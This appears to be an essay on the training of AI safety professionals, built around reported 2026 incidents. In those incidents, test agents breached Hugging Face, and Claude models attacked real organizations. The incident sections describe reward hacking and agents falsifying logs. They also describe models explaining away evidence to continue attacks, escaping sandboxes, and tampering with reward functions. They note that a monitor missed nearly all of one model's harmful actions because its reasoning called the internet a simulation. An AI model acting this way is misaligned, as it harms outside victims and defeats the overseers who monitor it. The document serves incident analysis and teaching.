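The isolation failed, and between 11 and 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for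 Redwood Research.

The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the behaviour partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without access to the original. It gained access anyway, copied the program, and earned a reward, which is a case of outer misalignment. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs behind the attack.

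The test also contained tasks that may have no solution. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's own tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one that had been solved. OpenAI also let some agents work for far longer than its products allow, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the board.

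OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues say they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. In this account, the agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they thought the scorer would read their logs and disqualify them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive for the attack.

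Better alignment would have prevented the break-in, because the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Anthropic's research offers some support. In a simplified simulation of the attack, none of its eight production models attacked Hugging Face, but a version of one model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

But the improvement would have to be very large. OpenAI's early experiments suggest that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside its task. As a crude estimate, a 100-fold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent started the main message board.

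### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own account gives the sequence:

| Date | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know about the board |
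| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents that were using a board and probing the internal network | The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of a shared software service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert revealed unusual activity on internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the tests, and the next day it linked its agents to the breach |

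Staff on call knew about a message board in June, but their leaders were still unaware of it in July. Information had also failed to reach the people in charge at NASA before the Challenger launch. OpenAI's staff may also have come to see the agents' rule-breaking as routine, a pattern known as the normalization of deviance. The dates don't show whether this happened, and OpenAI says it is still examining the practices that shaped its response.

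Stopping the test on 27 June would have prevented the breach only if OpenAI had kept it stopped until somebody understood the agents' behaviour. The pause in early July was too short for that. OpenAI repaired the software and resumed testing, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet through a different flaw. The repair did not address the impossible tasks or the habit of cheating that training had rewarded. To see that these problems mattered, the people in charge of restarting the test needed the kind of knowledge that alignment courses teach.

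OpenAI now expects teams that receive a serious alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, those who wanted a delay had to show that launching was unsafe. OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause or end a test.

The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the people who received the 27 June alert let the test continue.

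### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July that its models were responsible led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations.

The models were supposed to find a piece of secret information in a fictional company's network. Anthropic told them that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests. The three models behaved differently:

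- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it recognized that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company.
- An unreleased research model broke into another company's application, but stopped when it realized that the target was real.

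In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been following an instruction to attack and often described the internet as a simulation. By September it had revised that judgment and found two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

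Anthropic's researchers edited the evidence the models saw at particular points in the logs and reran them from there. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to attack when it saw clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The research model may have stopped by chance in the original run, since it continued in most of the reruns.

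An investigator who looked only at the contract and the network settings would have found a real cause of the breaches, but would have had no reason to doubt the July diagnosis. This is good evidence for technical training, because a student who can design experiments on a model can test the model's own explanation of what it did.

Organizational control would have worked too. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is sealed, monitor each run live, and check that every task has a solution. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the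 internet", which remain clear even if somebody has left a connection open. A statement such as "You do not have internet access" would be false in that case.

Testers cannot use a sealed sandbox when a test requires internet access. In a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for such a test, and it took unauthorized actions online. Better monitoring might have stopped it.

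### When the organization trains the misbehaviour

Training connects the model and the organization as causes, because people choose the tasks, write the reward functions and decide when a faulty task is fit to use.

By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. In some cases, automated monitors had caught the flaw but human reviewers had dismissed the warning as a false alarm. This is an organizational problem that may give a model the wrong goal.

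To see how much such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organizations' systems and tampered with its own reward function. Anthropic therefore suspects that flaws it failed to remove contributed to its incidents, but the link to the real breaches remains uncertain. In September the company reported that it had not found a single root cause of the biased reasoning and that milder forms had not increased during training.

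OpenAI had a similar difficulty. It tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that a model can solve every task in the intended way.

A lesson on reward misspecification would teach students to recognize a task that rewards cheating, but would be less likely to cover how many tasks a reviewer can check in a day, or what happens when a colleague needs a flagged task for a training run that starts the next day. A lesson on safety culture might cover the reviewer's position without explaining why a badly written task can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. Students need both lessons to understand how this kind of fault reaches a finished model.

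A model's behaviour can also defeat an organization's safeguards. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the logs from the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The monitor treated the activity as allowed because the model's written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

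### A late report and a shelved model

In the case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI's delay in telling the government matters as well as what happened at the portal. OpenAI learned of the incident in August and reported it on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later.

If an agent went beyond its task, better alignment might have prevented the incident, but it could not have shortened the wait for a report. That wait depends on who at the company decides what to disclose, how sure they need to be, and whether anyone has set a deadline. We can't tell from the two dates whether OpenAI was checking its facts or had failed to pass on the news.

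Companies can act faster than this. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved on the same day it found the evidence, but Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI named its models, and had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Anthropic notified the three organizations three days after it identified the breaches. The two it could reach had not noticed anything, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April.

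GPT-6.1 Astra is the only one of the four cases in which a company acted before a release could cause the harm it feared. OpenAI shelved the model after alignment tests. The company would have had less reason to do so if the model had been better aligned, but given the model it had, the outcome depended on testers who could find the problem and managers who were willing to give up a release because of it.

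The tester who saw the shop's agent delete files would hope for the same response. But a few months earlier, OpenAI had let a test continue after the alert of 27 June. The company may have learned from what happened that summer, or the evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra may have been harder to dismiss. One good decision isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### How the causes compare

The two incidents with the fullest evidence have causes of every kind:

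| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Agents joined an attack that they recognized as outside their task | Models explained away signs that a target was real, or assumed they were allowed to attack it |
| Test set-up | Impossible tasks, very long runs and a service that all the agents shared | An open connection, and no statement of which systems were off limits |
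| Contractors and suppliers | Unknown flaws in another company's software, and an outside benchmark with faulty tasks | A misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access |
| Disclosure | Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI knew its agents were involved | Anthropic notified the victims quickly once it looked, but months after the first breach |
| Management decisions | Staff let the test continue in June, and OpenAI resumed testing in July | Anthropic relied on one layer of defence and usually reviewed only a sample of logs afterwards |

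Each breach needed both a model that would attack and an organization that gave it the chance. Either a better model or better control could therefore have prevented the harm, and dividing the blame into percentages makes little sense. It is more useful to compare what else each remedy would prevent. Removing the model's tendency to cheat would also protect customers who run it in places the developer has never seen. Requiring staff to stop a test when they can't explain an alert would also catch accidents unrelated to the model's goals.

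Neither remedy is easy. In the spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had paused most new product features. It says this effort still missed evaluations, especially those run by outside contractors. Its pre-release tests had also failed to reveal how badly the models could behave. In a later simulation of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded that the setting was fake.

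Both companies also stopped some of their work after the incidents. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a system to block escape attempts, and some still needed a manual review at the end of August. The pauses gave staff time to repair both the models' training and the company's controls.

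### Who investigated what

The independent evidence on the Hugging Face incident is almost entirely about the agents. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 logs and six days at OpenAI's offices, but their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs and the earlier incidents in training. They could therefore check what the agents did and why, but the account of what staff knew in May and June comes from OpenAI. After the Uber crash, by contrast, the NTSB investigated both the software and the company.

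OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the investigators' report. The investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their judgement calls reflected a worry that companies might stop inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their findings.

Hugging Face, the victim, wrote its own analysis of the incident. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was working out what it could do. This supports the view that the agents were pursuing their task rather than trying to cause damage, but it can't show why OpenAI's staff let the test continue.

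The disagreements between these accounts show why outside access matters. OpenAI says that the agents' attempts to tamper with their logs never affected what its monitors saw. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small successful falsifications. The two claims may refer to different sets of logs, but checking this would require access to both.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping from tests or faking results. Its agreement with Anthropic lets employees share confidential information, which could help it find out why nobody noticed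 the open connection. METR's November report on Anthropic covered the speed of the company's research and was separate from the investigation of the breaches, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

### Teaching from the incidents

These cases count against the strongest form of the critique. A student who had learned about reward misspecification would understand one of the main causes of the Hugging Face attack, and might have predicted trouble from the impossible tasks. The same student might still not know what to do about the alert on 27 June. A course centred on the model therefore teaches some of the important causes but omits others that mattered just as much.

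A teacher could address this without adding a separate unit on organizations. After a class on reward hacking, the teacher could give students only what OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June and ask them to decide whether to stop the test. Students would write down whom they would tell, what would persuade them to restart the test, and which experiment would show whether the agents were likely to repeat the behavior. The teacher could then reveal what happened in July and ask whether the students' conditions for restarting would have prevented it.

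Anthropic's incidents would suit a second exercise. One group of students writes the instructions for a contractor building a cyber test, and another looks for anything the contractor could misunderstand. Both groups then read Anthropic's July diagnosis and propose an experiment that could prove it wrong. For this they can use the released log of the Mythos 5 run, which includes the reasoning that misled the monitor.

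## Whether graduates are prepared for standards, assurance and governance work

Critics claim that alignment graduates are less able to do standards, assurance and governance work because their courses concentrated on the model. Whether they are right depends on what people in these jobs do. A student practises a small part of assurance work, for example, by writing instructions for a contractor and then watching classmates misread them. Most of the evidence comes from employers, governments and researchers who were not writing about alignment courses, so applying it to alignment graduates is an inference.

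### How people write and use a standard

A technical standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way of doing something. For an international standard, national standards bodies appoint experts to a committee. The experts write a draft, the national bodies comment on individual clauses, and the experts revise the text until enough countries vote for it. This usually takes years, and many of the experts work for companies with a commercial interest in the wording.

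ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routine checks an organization uses to run its AI. An organization that follows it has to assess the risks of its AI, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may make mistakes.

If the shop applied for a certificate, an auditor would ask for its risk assessment of the coding agent, the name of the person responsible, and a record of what changed after the agent deleted the backups. The auditor would not normally test the agent. Two shops could therefore hold the same certificate even if one shop's agent deleted the wrong files ten times as often as the other's.

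A certificate's reliability also depends on the organization that issues it. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, has been developing a way to check the competence of organizations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

Standards have a legal role in the European Union. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations, to turn the general requirements of the AI Act into detailed ones. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer who follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Developers can prove compliance in other ways, but they then have to work out for themselves what the law requires.

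Writing such a standard takes technical as well as legal knowledge. Suppose a draft requires that the person overseeing an AI system be able to stop it within ten seconds. That would suit a program that ranks job applications, but an agent that deletes 500 files a second could delete 5,000 in that time. An expert on agents would want the agent to wait for approval before it deleted anything. Somebody else on the committee would have to ask whether a small company could afford to have a person approve every deletion.

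PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that EU negotiators postponed parts of the Act so that the necessary standards would be ready. The Commission had wanted to link the delay to the standards' progress, but according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final law sets fixed dates. If the standards are late, companies will have to comply without them and will need more people who can interpret the Act.

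### An assurance case for the shop's agent

An assurance case is the same kind of argument as a safety case, but its main claim doesn't have to be about safety. Suppose the shop wants to give its agent write access to the live systems again so it can clear out old files. The main claim might be that while the agent does this job, the shop can always recover its order records. This claim is deliberately narrow, so the shop would need other claims to cover leaked data or wrong prices.

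| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot delete the backups | An engineer signed in with the agent's account and tried to delete one, and the system refused |
| The backups work | Last week staff restored all 40,000 order records from one |
| The agent seldom tries to delete valuable files | It made no such attempt in 300 test jobs |
| Staff will know if a backup disappears | They removed one on purpose, and an alarm reached the engineer on call within four minutes |

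The agent could permanently destroy the order records only if it deleted both the live copy and the backups, and it has no permission to delete backups. If that protection failed, the alarm would give staff a chance to make a new backup while the live copy still existed. The restoration test checks that the backups work. The other safeguards are also needed less often if the agent seldom tries to delete valuable files.

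Seeing no attempts to delete something valuable in 300 test jobs doesn't rule out a rate slightly below 1%, or nearly 100 attempts in 10,000 jobs. If the agent made an attempt in one job out of 100, the chance of seeing none in 300 jobs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This estimate holds only if the test jobs resemble real ones and the agent doesn't behave better when it recognizes a test.

A reviewer should also look for reasons accurate evidence might fail to support a claim. Here she finds that the agent can edit the shop's maintenance programs, one of which runs every night with administrator permissions. The agent can't delete backups from its own account, but it could add a line to the nightly program that deletes them all. It wouldn't need a hidden goal to do this. If told to save space, it might decide that the nightly program should clear out old archives too.

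The engineer's test result is still accurate, but it no longer shows that the agent cannot delete the backups. The shop could repair the case by moving its backups to a storage service that blocks all deletions for 30 days, whoever requests them. An engineer would then repeat the test from the agent's account, the nightly program and an administrator's account. The shop would need to review the case whenever it changed the agent, the programs or the storage.

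An alignment course should prepare a student well to question the 300 test jobs. The problem with the nightly program is harder for such a student to find, because finding it requires knowledge of the shop's systems and the habit, which STPA trains, of asking what else could issue the same command.

### What the AI Act will require of operators

Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the duties of organizations that use high-risk AI systems. These were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

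The shop's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, because clearing out files is not one of the uses the Act lists. The Act may therefore do little to create safety jobs around agents of this kind. But if the shop used AI to rank job applicants, it would have several duties under the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*:

- use the system according to its instructions;
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
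- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative;
- monitor the system, and if it may pose a risk even when used as instructed, suspend it and tell the supplier and the authorities;
- report serious incidents immediately, to the developer first;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it is using the system to help decide about them.

The updated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the July amendments left the wording on oversight unchanged. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often try to prove oversight with an organizational chart. They instead need a named reviewer with the power to decide, an agreed trigger for stepping in, somewhere to take a problem, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

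Suppose the shop names a manager as its reviewer, and she approves 300 rankings without changing one. Either the system is excellent or she is approving its rankings without reading them. An auditor could give her 20 old applications without the AI's ranking, ask her to rank them, and compare her list with the AI's. If the lists differ a lot, she probably wasn't checking carefully. A student who has learned to design tests for a model could also design this one.

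But training alone would not satisfy the Act, because the manager also needs authority and support. If she would lose her job for delaying a hire, the shop has not given her real authority.

The July amendments also revised a separate duty on AI literacy. A&O Shearman describes it as an obligation of means, which requires effort but not a guaranteed result. This duty may create more demand for short courses for ordinary staff than for safety specialists. The White House accord also creates demand for auditors. They will examine developers of advanced models, so technical alignment training may be more useful to them than to someone who audits the shop.

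### Which skills carry over

The table compares tasks in standards, assurance and governance work with what students practise in alignment courses. The ratings are judgements based on published schedules and assignments, and they don't measure what graduates can do.

| Task | Practice in a typical technical alignment course |
|---|---|
| Test a model or agent | Often substantial, since students design evaluations, attack models and repeat published experiments |
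| Judge whether evidence supports a claim | Good for experiments on models, but limited for permissions, staff or company records |
| Find hazards across an organization | Little |
| Write requirements | Indirect, through work on badly specified rewards |
| Audit an organization | Little |
| Turn a law into company rules | Little, except in some governance sessions |

Writing requirements overlaps with alignment. Suppose the shop writes, "The agent must not delete anything in the backup folder." A student who has studied reward hacking might notice that the agent could move the backups to the temporary folder, which the shop empties every night. A better requirement is that the shop must always have a working backup less than 24 hours old. It describes the result the shop wants, so it covers ways of losing the backups that nobody has thought of.

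The student would still have to decide who checks the backup, how often, and what happens if it fails. The engineers might object that daily checks take too long, and the finance manager might refuse to pay for more storage. Alignment courses give students little practice in settling such disputes.

Skill at questioning measurements should also be useful outside laboratories. Assurance firms, for example, need people who can tell when a reassuring score measures the wrong thing. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

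### What the UK found about auditors

The roadmap also describes research with the Alan Turing Institute on the skills AI auditors need. The research found that every auditor needs to know about risks and ways to reduce them, the relevant rules and ethics, and the sector where the AI will operate. Auditors also need to be able to judge an AI system's wider effects on society.

Their other needs depend on the job. People who audit a company's governance need more leadership and strategic skill, while people who assess the technology need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. An alignment graduate would probably have more to learn before auditing a company's governance than before assessing its models. The critics' claim about graduates is too broad because it doesn't distinguish between the two jobs.

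British assurance firms told the government that they struggled to find people with all the necessary skills. They trained auditors themselves, partly because few courses were of practical use and the relevant ones were expensive. Existing certificates in AI governance, cybersecurity or internal audit might cover some of the skills, but the government found no clear and accessible route into the job. Law and computing graduates face the same problem, so narrow alignment courses can't be the main cause.

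The government's remedy is a consortium that will write a code of ethics and a skills framework for AI assurance. It launched in June 2026, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) by techUK, an industry association. (DSIT is the government's technology department.) There was no agreed framework at the time, and techUK observed that practitioners were "largely piecing it together themselves". techUK's *One year on* reports that the consortium was still working on the framework a year after the roadmap came out. A teacher preparing students for British assurance work would have had no agreed list of skills to teach.

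Auditors, however skilled they are, often can't get the information they need, because companies worry about trade secrets or don't keep proper records. An auditor could miss OpenAI's alert of 27 June, for example, if the company never showed her the log.

The roadmap's evidence on shortages comes largely from assurance firms, which would benefit from public spending on training. The government also wants the sector to grow, and estimates it could be worth more than £18.8 billion by 2035, up from about £1 billion in 2024. A firm that says it can't find skilled people may mean it can't find them at the salary it offers.

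### What employers and course designers report

The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* draws on the largest survey here, which covered more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024, and on case studies of seven companies. The survey and report come from the IAPP, a professional association with roots in privacy work, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

Of respondents, 77% said their organization was working on AI governance. Only ten expected not to need more staff for it over the next year, but just 8% said their organization was recruiting AI governance professionals. Many organizations probably planned to give the work to existing staff. About half of AI governance professionals were in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams.

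Respondents could name several obstacles to AI governance:

- 49% named a lack of understanding of AI and the technology behind it.
- 49% named a lack of understanding of their organization's compliance duties.
- 31% named a shortage of qualified AI professionals, according to the report's chart, although its summary gives 23.5%.
- 13% named a lack of professional training or certification.

These figures only partly support the critics. Employers needed people who understood the rules, but just as many needed people who understood the technology, and an alignment graduate could help with that. Few respondents named missing training as an obstacle, though some who complained that nobody understood AI may have meant the same thing. Money is also a factor, since 77% of respondents who reported a shortage of qualified people thought their AI governance budget was too small, compared with 64%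 of all respondents.

The survey has several weaknesses as evidence about alignment graduates. It asked respondents to describe their organizations, not to compare graduates of different courses. Their answers date from spring 2024, well before the agent incidents of 2026. The IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report* states that its 2025 survey went to the association's own members. If the 2024 survey did too, privacy specialists may be overrepresented. The IAPP also offers a certificate in AI governance, so it benefits if employers think the work needs formal qualifications.

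Zare and colleagues studied teaching rather than employers. They mapped six courses from a dataset of 16, and three of the six belonged to one degree programme. They excluded courses that covered only technical implementation, which would have ruled out many alignment courses.

Of these six courses, those with more technical depth often explained harms more clearly but gave less attention to communication and governance practice. Courses that concentrated on social criticism often discussed harms without fully explaining the technology. The courses that combined these subjects best were built around cases or projects, which is a modest reason to prefer an assignment like the shop's assurance case to a separate lecture on institutions. But Zare and colleagues studied course materials, not students' work, so they can't say whether such assignments produce better professionals.

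Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in Higher Education*, describe a similar division, in which engineering students learn to build AI, law students learn the rules, and social science students learn about AI's effects, with little contact between them. They propose a governance course that covers bad data, badly chosen goals, failures in new conditions, misuse by people, and weak oversight. Badly chosen goals and failures in new conditions are standard topics in alignment courses, so at least one group of governance teachers thinks its students need some of what those courses teach. They also say the field lacks strong evidence about which teaching methods work.

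### Safety staff wherever AI is deployed

How much these skills matter depends partly on where graduates will work. One argument on AI safety forums in 2026 was that safety expertise shouldn't be concentrated in AI laboratories, because every organization that deploys AI needs some of its own.

The argument starts from the fact that a developer can't see how each customer uses its model. The engineer at the shop might begin by checking every command, then approve them in batches when she is busy, and a month later let the agent run overnight. Each change is small and saves time. Only somebody at the shop can notice the trend, so somebody there needs the skill to recognize the danger and the authority to object.

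Other industries already work this way. Airlines have their own safety managers, even though other companies design the aircraft. In 2011, American bank regulators told banks to manage the risks of the mathematical models they used, including models they had bought. The regulators expected each model to be challenged by informed people who were independent of its developers.

One objection is that a small shop can't afford a specialist. Supporters answer that the effort should depend on how many people the AI affects. The shop could give one employee part-time responsibility and the power to switch the agent off, while a hospital group might need a team. They also accept an exception for the gravest dangers, such as a model helping somebody release a deadly virus. No customer can undo that damage, so the developer has to provide the safeguards.

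Supporters also claim that enough people could do this work but there are too few paid positions. Their evidence is that training programmes turn away most of their applicants, but people who apply to learn a skill don't have it yet. The IAPP survey partly supports the claim about positions, since almost every organization expected to need more people for AI governance but few were recruiting specialists.

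If the argument is right, many safety jobs will be in banks, hospitals and software companies. A course that prepares students only for laboratory research would then suit a smaller share of the jobs.

Others think people learn governance best in ordinary institutions. They say newcomers are too quick to join or found small organizations that depend on grants, and recommend a stable job outside the AI safety community first, perhaps in a government department or an international body such as the OECD. On this view, a graduate might learn more about auditing from a year of checking whether a bank's staff follow its lending rules than from another course on AI.

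Some of the survey evidence fits this view. In the IAPP's case studies, companies with newer AI governance programmes often assigned them to managers with experience in fields such as privacy. British assurance firms also trained auditors at work, but partly because useful courses were scarce and expensive, so their practice doesn't show that workplaces teach the subject better than a good course would.

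People can also learn bad habits at work. A young engineer who joined the space shuttle programme in 1985 would have learned from respected colleagues that eroded seals were acceptable. If she had already studied how organizations come to accept warning signs, she might have been more likely to question that judgement.

### How to test the claim

None of this evidence compares graduates of different courses, but an experiment could. An online programme could randomly assign volunteers to two versions of a 30-hour course. One version would be entirely technical, and the other would replace a quarter of that material with hazard analysis, requirements and assurance cases. Random assignment matters because people who choose a governance course are probably more interested in governance already.

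Six months later, both groups would work on a system they hadn't seen before, such as an agent that orders medicines for a hospital. They would look for hazards, write requirements, find the weak step in an assurance case, and design an experiment to test whether the agent's strange orders were a fluke or something it had learned in training. Experienced assessors would mark the work without knowing which course each person had taken.

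The experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose the new material raised scores by half a standard deviation, which would put an average student from the mixed course ahead of about 69% of students from the technical one. With 64 people in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 40% dropped out, as in the Harvard reading group, researchers would need to start with about 107 in each group.

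Both groups would then get the same month of workplace training and take a second test. If the technical group caught up, the narrower course would have done little lasting damage to its graduates' prospects in assurance. If it stayed behind on assurance and did no better on the experiment, the critics would have good evidence for their claim about graduates. If it did worse on assurance but better on the experiment, there would be a trade-off between the two kinds of teaching, and teachers would have to choose according to the jobs their students wanted.
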